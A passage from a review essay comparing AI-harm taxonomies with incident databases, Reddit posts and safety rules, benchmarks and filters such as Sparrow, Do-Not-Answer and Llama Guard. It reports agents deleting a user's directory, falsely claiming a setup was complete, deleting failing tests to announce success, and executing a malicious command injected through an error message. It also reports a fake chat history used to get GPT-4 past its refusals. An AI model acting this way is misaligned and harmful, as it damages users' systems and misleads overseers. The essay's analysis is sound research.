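| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The 40% is what remains after subtracting the researchers' other five shares from 100%. The developers' shares include copied warnings, but the same two are largest when only the 2,863 distinct risks are counted, so copying probably doesn't explain the pattern.

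Developers write mostly about what they can test, such as a model's trouble with "texts longer than 128 tokens". Their two main concerns, bias and technical failure, are reasonable, since they account for 51% of the incidents. Developers write much less about what other people might do with a model, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of the incidents. In one card for a text-to-video model, the developers warn that it "outputs realistic faces" but don't mention that the faces could be used for fraud.

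Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers overlook malicious use too. Their evidence is weak because the percentages measure different things. Researchers can cover fraud with one heading however common it is, but each new scam in the news can add another incident. About seven in ten documents in the MIT Repository mention malicious use, which suggests that researchers do not overlook it.

The gap between the researchers' 17% and the 22% for incidents may also be wider because human coders labeled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labeled the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the Repository's entries, it put 32 risks under malicious use that human coders had put elsewhere, about 3% of the 967. If it tended to do the same with incidents, this could account for much of the difference.

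Rao and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the developers' risks under DeepMind's 2023 scheme. "Representation and toxicity" received over 62% of them, compared with 44% for the closest MIT domain. DeepMind's scheme has no area for a model that works badly, but GPT-4o had to assign every risk to one of the six areas, and it put technical faults that had no clear place in the scheme under representation and toxicity. The 62% figure therefore exaggerates developers' concern about bias, since more than a third of their warnings concerned bugs, errors and other limits. A scheme that lacks a category needs at least an "other" heading, or the risks that don't fit will inflate one of its existing categories.

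### Harm to people who never used the system

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied incidents in more detail and sorted them by hand. They combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC's repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers practised on a tenth of them, coded the rest independently and settled every disagreement by discussion.

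For each incident, they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every contributing failure. When a report left the outcome unclear, they assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. This rule probably makes the incidents look somewhat worse than they were.

Li and colleagues started with categories from DeepMind's 2023 revision and from Abercrombie and colleagues, and revised them as they read. Both earlier schemes treated a privacy violation as a single harm, but the team made privacy and security a category, with separate entries for harms such as disclosure and the reuse of data for another purpose. They also added "overburdening ecosystems", a harm they had not found in earlier work, which occurs when generated material overwhelms a place meant for human work.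 For example, several magazines closed their online submission forms after a flood of poor machine-written stories. The final list has 41 harms in 12 categories.

A separate list contains 14 "failure modes", or ways in which a system, its makers or its users cause harm. It includes malicious use, which is one of DeepMind's six risk areas. A coder can therefore record both the psychological harm of a fake nude picture and its cause, malicious use. None of the 14 failure modes covers misalignment, although it would fit well on such a list.

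The most common category of harm was loss of autonomy, with 178 cases. Nearly all involved impersonation (108) or the loss of rights over one's work or likeness (69). Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40% of the total.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake video or an editor with a full inbox. Loss of autonomy affected non-users in all but one case. Li and colleagues argue that this weakens accountability. People who choose a technology for its benefits usually accept some of its risks, but here the users got the benefits and the harm fell on other people, whom a safety label on a chatbot would not help.

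An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite. They analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, and the great majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system, usually without malice. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI itself. That is plausible, since cloned voices, unlike faulty robots, are made to deceive third parties. But Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, so part of the difference may come from the classification method.

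Text was the output in only 219 of the 499 incidents, so the result is also weaker evidence about language models than the total suggests. The rest involved pictures, video, sound or a mixture. Malicious use was the most common failure for every type of output except text, where a prevalent failure was hallucination, a model's presentation of false claims as facts. Hallucination was also the failure that most often harmed users themselves.

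A Canadian lawyer in a divorce dispute cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. She had not checked them, and said she had not realised that ChatGPT could make things up. Li and colleagues coded incidents like this as both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required both a false answer and a professional who trusted it. This supports DeepMind's argument for testing how people use a model as well as what it writes.

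### Complaints on Reddit

For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues at Google collected 5.7 million posts written on 1,000 Reddit forums between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a small Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to select about 575,000 posts that seemed to describe harm from AI or distress about it.

The same model then built a taxonomy. It summarised each post, described the concerns in short phrases such as "API token leaks", and merged similar phrases until about 43,000 remained. It then arranged the 20,000 most common phrases into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing taxonomy, whereas the MIT team and Li and colleagues had both adapted older lists. But the model's training data probably included such lists, so its categories may not be as independent of earlier taxonomies as they seem.

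Posts could fall into several categories. The most common was user frustration, with 45% of posts, followed by hallucinations and other inaccuracies with 16% and psychological distress with 14%. "Low-severity annoyances" alone accounted for 99,458 posts, more than the whole category of hallucinations. Many of these complaints are about things such as clumsy formatting or long-winded answers, which hardly set back anyone's interests. Rowe and colleagues kept the selection broad to avoid missing new harms.

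Two researchers compared the Reddit taxonomy with the MIT Repository's 24 subdomains. The taxonomy covers 13 of them fully, including discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, and eight partly. For example, it has a heading for AI agents that take unwanted actions, which is only one aspect of misalignment, and it includes cyber attacks but not weapons. It does not cover the concentration of power, environmental harm or AI welfare at all. Reddit users write about these subjects, but too rarely to produce a heading. Over 70% of the posts concern harm to the person writing.

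The posts also contain harms that expert lists lack or mention only in general terms. The clearest example, found in about 8,500 posts, is grief when a company withdraws or changes an AI companion. These posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Some users wrote as if they had lost a friend. Others denied having an AI friend but missed the old model's tone and wanted to be able to choose that model.

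A separate heading for this grief is useful because the harm occurs when the relationship ends, even though the grief could be treated as a symptom of emotional dependence on AI, which expert lists already include. A company might cause this grief by retiring a model because users had become too attached to it. Rowe and colleagues point to remedies that readers would not infer from a list of dependence risks, such as advance notice, a gradual withdrawal and a readable copy of old conversations.

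The number of posts about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their home directory. Another user's coding agent, trying to fix an installation error, ran a malicious command hidden in the error message, which let an attacker into the computer. A third user's agent repeatedly reported that a system was "fully set up" when part of it did not exist. These reports resemble the earlier example of a model that deletes failing tests and announces success. Readers can't tell from a post whether the agent had learned to report success regardless of the outcome or had made a mistake, but either way the user can't tell what the agent has done.

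Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI made up a steadily growing share of the posts, and many came from workplaces. Employees described managers who didn't know what AI could do but ordered them to use it, then left them to correct its output. An incident database would probably miss this extra work, because it is spread over many months and is not a news event.

Existing categories at least partly cover some of the other harms presented as new. Rowe and colleagues list unfair pay algorithms for delivery drivers and other gig workers among the harms missing from the MIT taxonomy, but their own comparison matches this subcategory to the MIT subdomains for unequal performance and worse jobs. The MIT taxonomy only lacks a separate heading for it. A separate heading can still matter in practice, because the designer of a delivery app is more likely to act on "gig economy" than on "decline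 in employment quality".

### Why none of these sources counts harm

The percentages from these studies do not measure how often each harm occurs, partly because of how events get into the data.

Incident databases overrepresent the dramatic cases that the press prefers and miss failures that companies keep quiet about. Students and employees also have reason to hide their use of AI. Li and colleagues therefore expect the databases to contain too many deepfakes and too few problems from design, development or secret use.

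Slow harms are also mostly missing, because both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden. Among the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues coded one case of job loss, one of addiction, one of overreliance and two of environmental harm. These low counts follow from the definition and don't show how common the harms are. Measuring generative AI's pollution, for example, takes records of electricity and water use, which neither newspapers nor Reddit users collect.

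The same gap affects the finding that most of the people harmed are non-users. Dependence and the loss of critical thinking develop gradually and would mostly harm users. If the databases recorded these harms, non-users might no longer be the majority.

Reddit posts capture some of these slower harms but are also biased. The site's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. One person can write many posts, and a post about a feared future harm can count as much as one reporting an injury. More than half of the posts about lost companions came from three forums.

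The choice of forums also makes the reported growth in complaints hard to interpret. Rowe and colleagues picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harm in May and June 2026, then collected their posts back to January 2025. Forums chosen for a high share of complaints at the end of a period will tend to show an increase over that period, even if complaints across Reddit stay level. Sudden peaks that coincide with a product's withdrawal are more convincing than the general rise.

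Automatic sorting adds further errors, which can be estimated. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the model had accepted as describing AI harm and 50 that it had rejected. Their published scores imply that 35 of the accepted posts were correct and that the model had wrongly rejected one of the others. This gives

precision = 35 / 50 = 70%  recall = 35 / (35 + 1) ≈ 97%.

Precision is the share of accepted posts that belong in the collection, and recall is the share of relevant posts that the model found. The recall figure holds only for a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. In the full data, the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it accepted. Applying the same error rates to all of them gives

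correctly accepted: 0.70 × 575,000 ≈ 402,000
wrongly rejected: 0.02 × 5,180,000 ≈ 104,000
recall = 402,000 / (402,000 + 104,000) ≈ 80%.

The model may therefore have missed about a fifth of the relevant posts, though this estimate is unreliable because it rests on a single error among 50. About 170,000 of the 575,000 accepted posts probably don't describe AI harm. The researchers expected the later sorting to remove such posts, but it put only 21,629 under "other", so many presumably remain under the 12 headings.

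People also find the sorting difficult. Two researchers who checked the model's labels on 60 posts agreed with each other 72% of the time before discussion. In the latest version of *The AI risk repository*, Slattery and colleagues could place only 1,506 of 1,725 entries in a domain, because the others lacked detail or did not describe a risk.

Even if every case were sorted correctly, the counts would not measure how likely each harm is. To say that fraud is more likely than a dangerous medical answer, one would need to know how many people used AI for each purpose and how many of them were harmed. These studies can still prove that a harm occurs by documenting a few cases well, and that a taxonomy is incomplete by finding a harm that fits none of its categories.

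### The anticipated risks of 2022

Weidinger and colleagues expected more of their "anticipated" risks to become "observed". They required only evidence of a risk in a model to call it "observed", whereas the table records whether anyone has been harmed.

| Risk anticipated in 2022 | What incidents and users' reports show by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Code for cyber attacks | Has occurred, and agents now carry out attacks as well |
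| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Has occurred, often with fake voices or video |
| Overreliance on human-like systems | Has occurred, both emotionally and in professional work |
| Damage to creative economies | Has occurred in particular cases; total loss unknown |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Many workers report it; total effect unknown |
| Illegitimate surveillance and censorship | Workers report AI monitoring; little evidence on governments |
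| Exploiting trust to obtain private information | Users confide and regret it; deliberate exploitation unproven |
| Nudging, deception and manipulation | A few incidents |
| Correctly inferring sensitive information | Counted together with leaks, so unclear |
| Unequal access to benefits | Hardly visible in this kind of evidence |

Disinformation is not in the table because DeepMind already counted it as observed in 2022. Li and colleagues coded 95 cases of political manipulation or interference. A false picture of an explosion at the Pentagon also caused a brief fall in the US stock market.

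The most recent evidence is on cyber attacks. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a clear increase since September in attacks that used autonomous AI tools. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, attackers had taken over software that organisations use to test their own defences. This software looks for systems exposed to the internet and quickly tries lists of weak passwords. The attacks led to break-ins and disrupted organisations' work. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* adds that attackers combine these tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models.

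DeepMind had expected models to help people write malicious code. The new tools go further by searching for a weakness and exploiting it themselves. But the NCSC found that attackers were using old weaknesses, but faster and more persistently. This fits DeepMind's broader expectation that models would make existing crimes cheaper to commit.

It is harder to establish how much damage AI has added. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 80 were nationally significant. Both figures include attacks whether or not they involved AI.

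Fraud has also clearly occurred. Swindlers used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada, and others defrauded companies by imitating their executives. Rowe and colleagues assigned 16,076 posts to fraud, scams and impersonation. DeepMind's example was a scam conducted in writing, but the best-documented cases involve voices and faces, so they are better evidence for the general risk of fraud than for fraud through text.

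The amount of emotional reliance found depends heavily on the evidence used. Li and colleagues found one incident of addiction and one of overreliance among 499 incidents, while Rowe and colleagues assigned 19,100 posts to addiction, dependency and overreliance. Another 5,393 posts concern severe mental health crises or self-harm. The posts are users' own accounts, sorted by a model that makes mistakes, and nobody has checked them against medical records. Even so, sorting errors could not plausibly account for all 19,100 posts. The lawyers who trusted invented cases are firmer evidence of professional overreliance, because a court caught their mistake.

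A related risk was that companies would exploit what people confide in a chatbot. One Reddit user had treated a chatbot as a therapist and described intrusive thoughts to it. The user later deleted the account but remained terrified that the conversations would leak or reach the police. This case shows that people tell chatbots things they may regret, but not that a company used the information against anyone.

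The evidence on surveillance is similarly incomplete. One worker quit on the first day of a job after learning that AI was searching recorded calls for key words and monitoring productivity through cameras. DeepMind had mainly considered governments that search for dissent. People under such a government have good reason not to describe the surveillance on a public forum, so a shortage of posts is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

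Rowe and colleagues assigned 24,336 posts to lost work and livelihoods, and 40,959 to anxiety about AI, which includes fear for one's career. The posts make it likely that some people have lost work to AI, but they don't show how many, or whether others found new jobs because of AI. To find that out, economists would have to compare employment in similar occupations that adopted AI at different rates. The posts are better evidence for DeepMind's narrower concern about the quality of work, because employees can judge whether correcting a machine's output has made their jobs worse.

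Creative workers have similar trouble proving their losses. Magazines closed their submission forms, and 5,847 posts are about the imitation of artists' styles or the unauthorised reproduction of their work. An illustrator may know that a model can copy her style without knowing which clients would otherwise have hired her.

Unequal access is the hardest of the ten to check this way, because people without a good internet connection are unlikely to complain about AI on Reddit, and journalists are unlikely to report that someone missed out on its benefits.

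## From risk categories to training rules, tests and filters

A paper can cite a taxonomy of harms without using it, so a high citation count is weak evidence that the taxonomy changed how anyone builds models. Papers that state which categories became training rules, test questions or filter labels are better evidence. The clearest example for DeepMind's six risk areas is a DeepMind paper. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a research chatbot that answered factual questions and could search the web for evidence.

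### Sparrow's 23 rules

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which the team made into a chatbot by showing it a sample conversation. This early version rarely wrote anything harmful unless users provoked it, so the team had few failures to learn from and consulted published work on what might go wrong. They took candidate risks from three of DeepMind's six areas and wrote rules against them.

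| Area of DeepMind's taxonomy | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 7 | No stereotypes; no threats |
| Misinformation harms | 7 | No financial advice; no claims to have acted in the real world |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 4 | No claims to have feelings; no pretending to have a body |
| None | 5 | Stay on topic; no needless repetition |

Other sources also shaped the rules. The rules on hate and harassment follow a separate taxonomy of harmful content online, because the team thought words like "toxicity" were too ambiguous. A lawyer at the company helped with the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. The rule against endorsing conspiracy theories has no counterpart in DeepMind's taxonomy.

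Glaese and colleagues chose harms that a short rule can describe and that training on human judgements can reduce. This excluded environmental damage, which no wording of a reply can prevent, and most privacy harms, which they thought developers must address earlier, when training the underlying model. They dropped a possible rule against publishing someone's private details because they could not see how to phrase it. They did not aim for a complete list, and warned that the rules needed substantial expansion before real-world use.

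Laura Weidinger, the first author of DeepMind's taxonomy, was one of six people who worked on the social aspects of Sparrow, including the choice of rules. Sparrow is therefore good evidence that DeepMind used its own taxonomy, but it doesn't show that the taxonomy influenced other developers.

### How a rule became part of training

The team gave each paid participant one rule, asked them to get the chatbot to break it, and then asked whether the chatbot had broken it. This produced 14,576 conversations. The team trained a copy of Chinchilla on these judgements to estimate the probability that the chatbot had followed a given rule, and trained other copies to predict which of several replies people would prefer.

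Sparrow then went through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out replies and adjusts the model towards those that earn higher rewards. The reward for a reply was

R = preference + (1/n) · Σ ruleᵢ − penalties for length and bad formatting,

where n is the number of rules and ruleᵢ is higher when the reply is more likely to follow rule i. The formula has no term for severity, so it doesn't treat a threat as worse than a needless repetition. Glaese and colleagues point out that developers could change the weights later, because people judged each rule separately.

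The rules affected Sparrow's behaviour. When the team trained a model only on people's preferences, participants liked its replies much more but also got it to break rules more often. Rewarding the model for following rules made it break them less often, as did including hostile conversations in its training.

In use, Sparrow wrote eight candidate replies, four of them with evidence from a web search, and showed the one with the highest score:

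score = p · (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n).

Here p lies between 0 and 1 and rises with people's expected preference for the reply, and rᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i. Suppose there are 23 rules, and a reply has a 1% chance of following one of them and is certain to follow the rest. The second factor is 0.01^(1/23) ≈ 0.82. If p is 0.9, the reply scores 0.74 and beats a reply that is certain to follow every rule but has a p of 0.7. The rules therefore work as preferences that a sufficiently attractive reply can outweigh.

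When participants tried to make Sparrow break a particular one of its 18 rules about harm and misinformation, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. The rate would presumably be lower in ordinary use, since most users aren't trying to make a chatbot break its rules.

Training reduced Sparrow's violations of most rules, but not of the rules against stereotypes, microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias), insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sparrow often found web pages that supported a stereotype or a piece of medical advice. Many of the people who compared replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have chosen replies that broke the rules. The team had also collected less data on these five rules.

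A shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. The rule against sexual aggression had the fewest ratings, only 284, and it is not among the five exceptions. The rule on medical advice had 1,168.

The team had limited work on the most unpleasant rules to protect participants. In 12 of 533 surveys completed after attempts to provoke the chatbot, participants reported that the task had affected their well-being more than similar work without harmful language. Among people who only read and rated conversations, 13 of 209 reported the same. These numbers are low, perhaps because the precautions worked. Still, a developer who wants a model to recognise hate speech needs people to read it, which conflicts with protecting them from harm.

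### Biases that no single reply reveals

Sparrow's rule on stereotypes forbids it to write that women make bad scientists. A chatbot could obey this rule in every conversation and still rarely mention women when people ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues call the stereotyped statement an instance harm, because one example is enough to identify it, and the omission a distributional harm, because it appears only across many replies.

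They looked for distributional harms with three existing tests. Two of these, Winogender and Winobias, test how a model interprets pronouns. If a mechanic tells a customer that "she" has fixed the car, a model that relies on stereotypes may decide that "she" is the customer. The third test, BBQ, asks questions about people from different social groups. Some of the questions don't give enough information to answer them, so the right reply is "I don't know".

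The bias score is

s = 2 · R / (R + C) − 1,

where R counts answers that fit a stereotype and C counts answers that go against one. A score of 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype, and 0 means an even balance. On Winogender, reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.06 to 0.10. On the unanswerable BBQ questions, it rose in 10 of 11 categories, and the average went from 0.05 to 0.10.

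For those unanswerable questions, the researchers multiply s by the share of questions that the model tried to answer. That share rose from 13% to 35%, because training made the model much less willing to say "I don't know". Dividing the averages by these shares gives

before: 0.05 / 0.13 ≈ 0.38  after: 0.10 / 0.35 ≈ 0.29.

The calculation is rough, since the scores are averages over different categories. But it suggests that the model gave more stereotyped answers because it guessed more often, while its guesses were no more biased than before. One plausible cause of the increased guessing is that people who compare replies tend to prefer an answer to an admission of ignorance.

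The size of the effect in normal use is uncertain, because the chatbot declined to answer any BBQ question under its usual instructions, so the team first showed it five worked examples. Still, the result points in the same direction as Welbl and colleagues' finding that detoxification, meant to reduce visible insults, made a less visible problem worse.

Sparrow's training method could not have corrected this bias, because each reward depended on one reply and the conversation before it, and no participant saw enough replies together to notice a pattern.

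Judging one reply at a time is better at catching harms that raters can recognise quickly, such as threats. Raters agreed less about subtle harms such as microaggressions. All of them lived in the United Kingdom and had English as their first language, and 81% were white. Their backgrounds may have affected how they judged slights against minorities. Their conversations could also provide little evidence of how well Sparrow served speakers of other languages, although one of the risk areas that its rules drew on includes lower performance for some languages.

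Some rules address slow harms. Dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, but a rater can tell immediately whether the chatbot claims to have feelings. Rules against such claims substitute for measuring dependence, and they help prevent it only if the claims contribute to it.

### Anthropic's separate aims

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It came out in December 2021, the same month as DeepMind's first taxonomy, so the idea of training a chatbot to be harmless is very unlikely to have come from the published taxonomy.

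For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues took their overall structure from Anthropic's three aims, but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They used DeepMind's risk areas to define much of what "harmless" and "correct" meant.

Anthropic's early training used no such list of rules. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked people to compare replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a single model to predict all these judgements. The raters applied their own ideas of harm. A developer can therefore train a model to avoid harm without a taxonomy, though using one might improve the result.

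Glaese and colleagues tested this with 1,078 conversations. In half of them, participants tried to break one specific rule. In the other half, they tried to break a general rule against harmful statements, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other raters then judged the conversations.

Raters agreed more when they considered specific rules. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 for whether it had broken the general rule. Specific rules also made automatic detection more accurate. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a detector trained on specific rules ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general detector. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

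The general rule's one advantage was that at least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at it revealed harms that no specific rule covered. All were misinformation or information hazards, one of the areas the team had left out. A developer who works from a list therefore still needs people to look for harms outside it.

This experiment supports using detailed rules in general, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's categories are better than another list of similar length, because the team did not compare them with one.

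### The Do-Not-Answer questions

Researchers outside DeepMind also used its taxonomy. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used the 2021 version to build a benchmark of 939 questions that a responsible chatbot should refuse, correct or answer only with care. It kept five of the six risk areas and divided them into 12 types of harm and about 60 specific risks.

| Risk area | Questions | Examples of what users ask for |
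|---|---|---|
| Information hazards | 248 | Private facts about people or organisations |
| Malicious uses | 243 | Help with crimes or disinformation |
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 176 | Agreement with a stereotype; insults; adult content |
| Misinformation harms | 155 | Support for false claims; medical or legal advice |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 117 | Help in a mental health crisis; friendship |

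Wang and colleagues dropped the area "Automation, Access, and Environmental Harms", explaining that they assumed models which handle only text and cannot operate other software. That explanation doesn't fit well, because "automation" in DeepMind's heading refers to the automation of people's jobs, and a text-only chatbot also uses electricity. A better reason for dropping the area is that no question to a chatbot can test for these harms. For example, a model's answer about carbon emissions doesn't show how much carbon its data centre emits.

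The five remaining areas changed too. In DeepMind's taxonomy, discrimination includes exclusionary language and worse performance for some groups. Neither is among the benchmark's 12 types of harm, because the benchmark consists of requests that call for caution and both problems can occur when a user asks an innocent question. Misinformation in the taxonomy mainly meant a model's own mistakes, but in the benchmark the user often supplies the falsehood and the model passes by disputing it.

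They used GPT-4 to write the questions. GPT-4 tended to refuse, so they gave it an invented chat history in which it had already listed risky categories and examples, then asked for more. They removed or rewrote questions that could have an innocent meaning. For example, someone who asks how to scare a person may be planning a game with a child.

Six models then answered all 939 questions, giving 5,634 replies. Three people judged each reply and settled disagreements by discussion.

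| Model | Harmful replies | Share of 939 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 3 | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT | 14 | 1.5% |
| Claude | 16 | 1.7% |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 2.4% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 52 | 5.5% |
| ChatGLM2 (7B) | 85 | 9.1% |

Sorting harmful replies by risk area helped show where these 2023 models failed. About half of Vicuna's harmful replies were information hazards, while ChatGLM2's were spread almost evenly over four areas. All three of LLaMA-2's harmful replies came from conversations in which it sounded too human and might have encouraged a user to rely on it.

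The ranking is less informative. Every question calls for caution, so a chatbot that refused to answer anything would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding harmless questions. They also note that LLaMA-2 may have given few harmful answers because it was less helpful.

The team used the labelled replies to train a small classifier to recognise harmful replies. Its accuracy was 98.1%, compared with 98.4% for GPT-4, but only 193 of the 5,634 replies were harmful, so a program that called every reply safe would be right 96.6% of the time. On F1, which gives the rare harmful replies more weight, the small classifier scored 80.4 and GPT-4 scored 87.1.

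### Llama Guard's filter

A filter checks what users type or what a chatbot writes, and can block it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes one that Meta released for other developers to use. The filter's six categories are violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Inan and colleagues call this a "sample taxonomy", based on risks that developers commonly try to reduce.

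Llama Guard is a language model that receives a list of categories with descriptions, followed by a conversation. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and the numbers of any categories that apply. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the reply counts as criminal planning.

Meta wanted other companies to be able to change the list, so during training the team sometimes took the categories that a conversation violated off the list and changed the conversation's label to "safe". If criminal planning is not on the list, the filter should let the advice about the tiger through. This makes Llama Guard adaptable, but it also teaches the filter to ignore any harm that is not on its list. A company that copied the six original categories would get no protection against leaked phone numbers or false medical claims,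 unless they fell under one of those categories.

The training data are also uneven. The team took prompts that people had written to provoke Anthropic's models, had one of Meta's models reply, and labelled 13,997 pairs of prompts and replies. Of the 7,447 unsafe replies, 4,292 (58%) involved criminal planning and only 96 (1.3%) involved suicide or self-harm. A quarter of the data was set aside for testing, which left roughly 72 unsafe replies about suicide or self-harm to train the filter. These proportions partly reflect what the people testing Anthropic's models thought to try, and don't show which harms are most common or serious.

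Llama Guard's standard for self-harm is strict. If a user expresses an intention to hurt themselves, even a kind reply counts as unsafe unless it links to suitable health services. Llama Guard affects what users read more directly than any taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues or Shelby and colleagues, because its categories determine what a product will block.

### The AILuminate benchmark

MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, has a similar list for comparing chatbots. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented a draft with 13 categories of hazard, seven of which had tests. The draft considered typical, malicious and vulnerable users. The later version, called AILuminate, has 12 categories. MLCommons says in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that the benchmark's grades should inform buyers and policymakers as well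 as developers.

The table groups the categories of all four projects under DeepMind's 2022 areas. The grouping is approximate for Llama Guard and AILuminate, which use their own headings.

| DeepMind's area | Sparrow | Do-Not-Answer | Llama Guard | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Stereotypes, insults, threats | Stereotypes, toxic language | Hate | Hate |
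| Information hazards | None | Private and confidential facts | None | Privacy |
| Misinformation harms | False claims, professional advice | False claims, professional advice | None | Specialised advice, defamation |
| Malicious uses | None | Crime, disinformation | Crime, weapons, drugs | Violent, non-violent and sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, weapons |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Claims to be human | Mental health, treating a chatbot as human | Self-harm, in part | Self-harm, in part |
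| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | None | None | None | Intellectual property, in part |

Llama Guard and AILuminate also have a category for sexual content, which has no clear place in DeepMind's 2022 list. Most of the other categories in Llama Guard and AILuminate cover illegal or dangerous content. This makes sense for companies that have to decide whether to block a reply, since they can often refer to existing laws and content policies. It is harder to decide whether to block a reply because it treats people unfairly.

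AILuminate, a leading industry test, covers only single exchanges of one prompt and one reply. MLCommons therefore excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions, and gives bias as an example. The benchmark can detect a hateful reply, but it isn't designed to detect whether a chatbot writes worse references for women. For the same practical reason, Sparrow's rules could not correct bias.

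Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that several leading models earned AILuminate grades of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse against prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. It also finds that training techniques meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse, which agrees with Sparrow's results. A buyer who compared models only by their AILuminate grades could miss a loss of fairness that came with better safety.

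### Taxonomies with no documented effect on training

The idea of representational harm has clearly influenced testing. Glaese and colleagues chose Winogender, Winobias and BBQ partly because each targets a specific representational harm, citing Blodgett and colleagues for the concept. BBQ's designers began with documented stereotypes about nine kinds of social group and wrote questions around them. But Glaese and colleagues used these tests only to measure Sparrow's bias, not to train it. The training reward included a rule against stereotyped statements but nothing to encourage an even balance across replies.

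Shelby and colleagues' five kinds of harm appear in Risk Cards, a format that Leon Derczynski and colleagues proposed in 2023 for documenting the risks of language models. Each card describes one risk, explains how it could lead to harm, places it in existing taxonomies and gives sample prompts and outputs. A tester can use a card to choose what to try and identify who might be hurt by the result. This use in assessment is documented, but there is no public evidence that any developer has turned the five kinds of harm into training rules.

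The MIT Repository has had a similar role. In *Measuring What Matters: A Framework for Evaluating Safety Risks in Real-World LLM Applications*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) at Singapore's Government Technology Agency recommend it as a starting point for organisations that want to test their own chatbots. They advise each organisation to choose the risks that matter for its product. A maker of aircraft parts may worry more about false technical answers than about hate speech, while the reverse may be true for the maker of a companion chatbot.

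The agency's own list has three main headings: undesirable content, specialised advice and political content. It includes political content because citizens expect public servants to be neutral. These headings differ greatly from the Repository's seven domains, so the Repository seems to have been mainly a source of ideas. The team wrote 1,600 basic test prompts and used standard attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. They then tested two chatbots before release, and developers fixed some of the problems they found.

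Goh and colleagues also advise organisations to separate two risks only if they need different remedies. This is a sensible rule for a test suite, but it removes distinctions that matter to the people affected. For example, a refusal may prevent both an insult to a religious minority and a sexual remark to a child, though the two cause very different harm. Goh and colleagues recommend focusing on concrete, present-day harms, and say that existential risk offers little practical guidance for such tests.

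These taxonomies may have influenced training, even though evidence of it is lacking. Companies do not publish all the instructions they give to raters, employees may have read the papers, and some of the researchers who wrote them worked for developers. But such an influence would be hard to confirm from outside, and citations can't establish it.

### Cheating by agents

One of Sparrow's rules forbade it to claim that it had taken any action in the real world, such as sending an email, because it could only talk. That rule would make no sense for the AI agents of 2026, which do send emails and change files. Users of an agent need to know whether it did what it reports. Do-Not-Answer also assumed that models could not operate other software.

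The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how priorities have changed. It sorts its tests into nine risk areas. Five are "general risks": security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias. The other four are "catastrophic risks": chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Most of the general risks resemble headings from DeepMind's taxonomy. Like nearly all the rules, tests and filters described above, the tracker leaves out environmental damage and effects on jobs.

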